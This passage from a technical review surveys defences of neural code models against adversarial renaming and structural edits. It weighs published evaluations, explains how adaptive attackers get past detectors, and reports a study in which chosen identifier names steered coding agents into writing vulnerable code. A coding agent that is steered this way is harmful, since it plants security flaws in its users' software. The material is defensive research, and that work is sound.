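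The adjustment formula depends on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Researchers draw this graph from their understanding of the problem. The test data can't confirm it, and it differs between papers on code.

In CausalVul's graph, an unobserved factor such as the programmer's experience influences both the code and the label. Rahman and colleagues write both that names and library calls influence the code and that the arrows run from the code to them. If the arrows run from the code, names and calls are its effects, and the backdoor criterion does not allow adjusting for them. If names and calls influence the code, the adjustment is valid only if experience affects the code solely through them. That is unlikely, since an inexperienced programmer probably also writes different logic.

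In Snopy's graph, the arrows run from the function to its spurious features and from there to the label. Cao and colleagues call this a backdoor path, but a backdoor path would have to begin with an arrow into the function. The diagram therefore can't guarantee that their training method works, though it still may, because mixing causal parts with various spurious ones can help a model even if the diagram is wrong.

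CausalVul also lacks training examples for some combinations of name and label. Some of the misleading names it uses occur only in vulnerable training functions, so the network has to extrapolate when a sound function has one of those names.

### Smoothing as an intervention

Zhao and colleagues connect causal adjustment with randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over random changes to its input. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they discuss film reviews. Professional critics use more jargon and also tend to be stricter, so a model may learn that jargon means a negative review. An attacker can then add jargon to a positive one. Treating the style n as a confounder gives

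p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn

This is the adjustment formula for a continuous quantity. A smoothed classifier has the same form if n is random noise and p(y | x, n) is the base classifier's output for x + n.

Their defence, CISS, applies this to text by adding Gaussian noise to a vector that represents the whole text. An encoder s produces the vector and also gives an upper limit, R̂, on how far any permitted word substitutions can move it. The usual smoothing calculation gives a radius R within which the answer can't change. The answer is certified if

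R̂ ≤ R

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model gives the same answer for 95% of the noisy vectors. With two classes, R is about 1.64. If the permitted substitutions can move the vector by at most 1.2, none of them can change the answer. Training adds a penalty unless R̂ is smaller than R by at least a chosen margin, so the encoder learns to keep permitted variants close together.

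On Yelp business reviews, CISS gave a correct and certified answer for 90.6% of the test texts, compared with 83.8% for the best competing method. On IMDB film reviews, the figures were 76.5% and 69.2%. CISS bounds the effect of replacing actual words, unlike SPACE, which trains on small shifts that may not correspond to any name. It allows any number of substitutions, but each new word must come from a fixed table of words with similar meanings.

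That condition is hard to meet for code because a local variable can have almost any name. A defender would have to either find an R̂ that covers all possible names or assume that attackers choose names from a fixed list. A list of synonyms for `inverse`, for example, is unlikely to include `CPUArchState`.

The certificate also doesn't depend on the causal interpretation, because, like the guarantee for images, it holds for any base classifier, whatever the true causal graph. The causal interpretation would hold only if the noise represented the styles in which people actually write and the base classifier estimated p(y | x, n) well.

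ENBECOME can also be read as an average over different names for one program. It changes the names in the input itself, whereas CausalVul leaves the attacker's names in R. But ENBECOME only misspells the submitted names, and the adjustment formula requires names drawn from P(z) independently of them.

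## What each kind of defence misses

The table compares the main systems from the earlier sections. "Finished examples" are edits that an attack had already found against the undefended model.

| System | Signal used | Edits covered | Access and training | Extra cost per input | Tested on adversarial edits | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier test | Distance between a name and its neighbours | One odd name, renamed or added | Name vectors; no training | One distance per name | Yes | No |
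| EP-Shield | Fit between names and code | Renaming | Separate 7B model; classifier unchanged | One or two runs of the 7B model | Finished examples | No |
| COOD, COOD+ | Match between comment and code | None in particular | Separate detector; needs comments | One run each for comment and code | No | No |
| LEO | Distance from the training data | None in particular | Separate detector | One run of the detector | No | No |
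| CodeImprove | Disagreement between layers | Names and some structure | Weights; one small classifier per layer | 50–59 s for flagged inputs | No | No |
| CodeDenoise | Answers that change after random renames | Renaming | Attention weights; one name model per classifier | 0.48 s on average | Small test, finished examples | No |
| SPACE | None; training on shifted name vectors | Renaming | Weights; retraining | None | Yes | No |
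| MARVEL | None; training on noisy name vectors | Mostly renaming | Weights; retraining of two copies | About three extra runs | Yes | No |
| ENBECOME | Majority answer over misspelled copies | Renaming | Answers only; no training | About 2–3 s | Finished examples | No |
| Normalize-and-predict | Standard form | 35 of 42 listed rewrites | Retraining | Applying the rules | Yes | Yes |
| CoDefense | Standard form | Renaming and listed rewrites | Retraining | Applying the rules | Yes | Not reported |
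| UniCode | Placeholders, then new names | Renaming | Retraining | One call to a language model | Yes | Not reported |
| CausalVul | Average over other functions' features | Names and inserted calls | Weights; retraining | 40 runs of a small network | Fixed edits | No |
| CausalCode | None; training on edited programs | Features chosen in advance | Weights; retraining | None | Yes | Not reported |

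Han and colleagues measured 0.010 to 0.016 seconds per input for models retrained with RoPGen or SPACE, and ENBECOME's vote takes more than a hundred times as long.

### Structural and mixed edits

Most of these systems defend only against renaming. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming and structural edits in one attack, and reports an average success rate 26.05 percentage points above that of two earlier attacks.

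Those two earlier attacks each make only one kind of edit, so their results are useful in themselves. ALERT renames variables, and DIP inserts code that never runs. The table gives their success rates, averaged over CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5.

| Dataset | ALERT (renaming) | DIP (inserted code) |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 79.6% | 54.1% |
| DiverseVul | 50.3% | 67.3% |
| Big-Vul | 53.4% | 65.3% |
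| Average | 61.1% | 62.2% |

Overall, the two attacks did about equally well. Renaming was clearly stronger only on Devign, on which SPACE, ENBECOME, CodeImprove and CausalVul were all tested. Results on Devign may therefore exaggerate how much a defence against renaming would help elsewhere. However, the main results don't include the models' accuracy before the attacks, so the models may have had low confidence in some of the answers that changed.

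A defence that undoes only renames can still stop some attacks that combine renames with structural edits. Suppose a model scores "defective" 3 points above "sound", and an attacker's renames and structural edits each lower this lead by 2. Together they bring it to −1 and change the answer. Undoing the renames brings the lead back to 1, which restores the original answer. But an attacker who expects this defence can put more effort into the structural edits, as Duan and colleagues did with Strike. Once these edits alone lower the lead by more than 3, undoing the renames no longer restores the answer.

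CoDefense has the best published results against purely structural edits, but its test may have been fairly easy. Du and colleagues built their 2023 version of StyleTransfer from eight common kinds of rewrite and limited it to 500 variants per program to reduce running time. If CoDefense was tested against this version, it faced only a limited sample of these edits, many of which a normaliser can easily reverse. An attack that uses the model's answers to guide its search would be a harder test.

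Converting code to a standard form helps only if that form covers the construct the attacker changed. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports that imposing fixed coding styles on the training data had "very limited success" against backdoor triggers made of rewrites that preserve the code's behaviour.

### Attackers who know the defence

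Tests on old attacks measure how often a defence catches edits that nobody chose with it in mind. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the edits that mislead a classifier. An attack that stops at its first misleading edit gets past the detector 10% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector can discard flagged edits and keep looking. If every misleading edit has the same independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of the first ten passes is

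1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a detector has a published catch rate of 90% and each edit is independent, an attacker who tries 22 misleading edits has about a 90% chance of getting at least one past it. Real edits aren't independent, because a detector may catch nearly every misleading edit to one function and few of those to another. But the published catch rate would still be a poor guide to how well the detector resists an attacker who can try many edits.

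In image recognition, defences have repeatedly failed against attacks adapted to them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, adapted their attacks to ten published detectors and got past all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making it harder to guide a search for inputs that mislead the model, but those inputs still existed. Adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

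A defence that withstands an adaptive attack may still fail if that attack was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences, even though their designers had tried to test them adaptively. Cullen and colleagues call this history a game of cat and mouse, in which each defence counters a particular attack and the next attack gets around it.

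This record doesn't prove that defences for code will fail in the same way, because image attackers can adjust every pixel by tiny amounts, while code attackers have to find valid edits. But defences for code show some of the same warning signs. For instance, MARVEL's random noise could lower an attack's success rate without making misleading names any rarer.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

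Flagging an edited program seems easier than classifying it correctly in spite of the edit. Tramèr (2022) argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difference is smaller than it looks, by proving that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Applied to renamed identifiers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a model and its detector are reliable for a function with up to four changed names. They accept the original and classify it correctly. For any version with up to four changed names, they either give the right answer or raise an alarm.
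2. An attacker changes two names.
3. The defender searches all versions that differ from the attacked one in at most two names, until the detector accepts one. The search must succeed, because the original is among these versions.
4. The accepted version differs from the original in at most four names, two from the attacker and two from the search. By the first step, the model's answer for it is correct.

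The defender can therefore classify the function correctly after any two renames. In general, a detector that is reliable up to a given distance can be used to build a classifier that is reliable up to half that distance. The search is far too slow for practical use, because with six identifiers and 10,000 possible names, there are about 1.5 billion versions with exactly two changed names.

The proof can be used to check published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any researchers have built, the detector was probably tested only against weak attacks. Tramèr found that most of the published image detectors he examined had reported such results.

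If a detector is reliable against any number of renames, the classifier that the proof builds from it must be too, because half of an unlimited number is still unlimited. That classifier has to give the same answer whatever the names are, so it can't use them as evidence. The share of functions for which the original system is both correct and safe from every renaming attack therefore can't exceed the accuracy of the best classifier that ignores names. A detector lets the model benefit from names on unattacked code, but it can't raise this limit.

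### What the tests of code defences leave open

Among the systems in the table, only normalize-and-predict has a published test against an attacker who knew about the defence. Wang and colleagues ran that test on their own defence in 2022, and the image results suggest that another team might find a stronger attack. However, the defence has a proof, and the accuracy that their approximate normaliser lost under attack shows roughly how far it fell short of the proof's condition.

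The tests of SPACE and MARVEL fall in between. They used standard attacks, but these appear to have searched for new edits against the retrained models. Such a search partly adapts to a defence automatically, because the model's responses reflect the new weights. The tests of EP-Shield, CodeDenoise and ENBECOME replayed finished examples, so the attack could not adapt.

An attack can also avoid a detector without being designed to. In their tests on defect and clone detection, Štorek and colleagues took replacement names from each task's training set so that the test would be fairer and the edited code would not be out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned models. This also removes much of what a detector of unfamiliar names would look for.

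### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 in 1,000 functions contains an adversarial edit, and a detector catches 95% of the edited functions but wrongly flags 5% of the unedited ones. Out of 100,000 functions, 100 are edited, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 unedited functions. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are due to an attack.

In general, if p is the share of edited inputs, d the share of these that the detector catches and a its false alarm rate, then

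P(edited | alarm) = d·p / ( d·p + a·(1 − p) )

The result depends heavily on p, and test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of unusual inputs than a real service would receive. Yan and colleagues tested COOD on equal numbers of ordinary functions and of each of four kinds of outlier, so four fifths of the inputs were outliers. With that mix, 99% of the alarms from the detector above would be correct, compared with 77% if 15% of inputs were outliers, as in their code search test. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common the outliers are.

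A stricter threshold helps mainly against crude attacks. On vulnerability detection, counting only a score of 1 as an attack cut the false alarm rate of EP-Shield's evaluator from 3.91% to 0.58%. The table combines these rates with the scores Mu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 for successful attacks on CodeBERT, again assuming that 1 in 1,000 inputs is edited.

| Attack | Caught at 2 or lower | Correct alarms | Caught at 1 only | Correct alarms |
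|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 99.9% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 14% |
| ALERT | 96.0% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 10% |
| Beam-Attack | 85.9% | 2.2% | 25.0% | 4% |

Even at the stricter threshold, at least six in seven alarms would be false, and three quarters of Beam-Attack's examples would go undetected. The Beam-Attack percentages are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 examples. GPT-4 also had the original code for comparison, so detection rates in practice are likely to be lower.

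A detector that catches 95% of attacks would need a false alarm rate just under 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 clean examples per task. Even if the evaluator had flagged none of them, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3%.

### Rejecting, reviewing or rewriting flagged code

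A service that rejects flagged code would turn away about 53 legitimate submissions for every attack it stopped. Attackers can also learn from rejections which edits to discard.

Human review avoids both problems, but at five minutes per function, checking 5,090 alarms would take about 424 hours, or roughly four and a half hours for each attack found. Reviewers don't have the original version either, so they can't easily tell whether somebody has changed the names. Looking for the defect itself makes more sense, and can be useful even when the alarm is false.

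Rewriting is faster, but the errors it introduces in false alarms can outweigh its benefit. Suppose it restores the correct answer for 90% of the 95 flagged attacks, or about 86 functions. If it makes the answer wrong for more than 1.7% of the 4,995 false alarms, it does more harm than good. CodeDenoise broke a much larger share of correct answers when it skipped its first check. A rewriter may also correct ordinary errors, so when attacks are this rare, its value depends mainly on what it does to unedited code.

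A second detector could reduce false alarms. If the service acted only when both detectors flagged the code, and each had the rates above and made independent mistakes, about 27% of the alarms would be correct. However, the service would now miss nearly 10% of the attacks. The real gain would also be smaller, because two detectors that both react to strange names will often make the same mistakes.

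Grouping alarms by user may work better. An honest user who submits 20 functions triggers one alarm on average, while an attacker who tries 20 edits triggers about 19. Du and colleagues found that the attacks with the highest success rates usually needed the most queries, so the strongest attacks may also be the easiest to notice. Attackers can avoid this by using a substitute model to find an edit that works and submitting only that edit, although it may fail against the real model.

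### Current language models

Most tests of these defences used CodeBERT or models of similar size, which are tiny by current standards. Newer systems are also sensitive to names. *NameTrap* (October 2026) tested six coding agents, which use a language model to read and edit a software project's files. Its attack renames identifiers to steer the agent towards introducing a security vulnerability. It also tested files with random and neutral names, to check that the choice of names mattered. The table shows the attack success rates over four categories of vulnerability.

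| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | Chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| Average of all six | 6.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% |

The chosen names were nearly five times as effective as neutral ones on average, and at least as effective as both neutral and random names for every agent and category. Random names also had an effect, reaching 60% for Claude Code in the weak cryptography category, so losing the original names can be enough to make an agent's work less secure.

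The same agent can run on different language models, so the agents' names don't show which models were used. At least one of *NameTrap*'s experiments ran the agents on Qwen-3.5-27B, a compressed model of moderate size, with prompts in Traditional Chinese. The results therefore don't necessarily apply to the strongest commercial models.

The results for neutral names suggest a possible defence, in which a program replaces every identifier with a neutral name before the agent reads the code. This would remove the attacker's names and might lower the attack's success rate from 31.1% to around 6.6%. UniCode's first stage does something similar for classifiers. But an agent has to write code that fits the rest of the project, so the defence would need to restore the original names afterwards. It would also have to leave names from outside libraries unchanged and deal with comments that mention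 the old names.

There is much less evidence on how existing defences would work for large models. ENBECOME's results for StarCoder and CodeLlama are hard to interpret because both models were close to guessing even on unedited code. The denoising methods in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* worked on larger models, but those results don't show whether the methods would resist an attacker who adapts to them. There appear to be no published results on coding agents for any system in the table.

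Several of these defences would be hard to use with a closed model or a coding agent. SPACE, MARVEL, CodeImprove and CausalVul need access to the model's weights, so they can't protect a closed model, whose provider keeps the weights private. Voting needs only the model's answers, but if an agent reads 50,000 tokens of code for a task, voting over 100 copies of that code means reading five million tokens. The agent would also write 100 different programs, and there is no obvious way to take a majority among them.

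EP-Shield's seven-billion-parameter model is more than 50 times the size of CodeBERT, so checking a function takes far more computation than classifying it with CodeBERT. The same check would add relatively little computation in front of a much larger language model. But EP-Shield's evaluator would probably still miss natural names such as `RAW_QUERIES` in the attack on GitHub Copilot.
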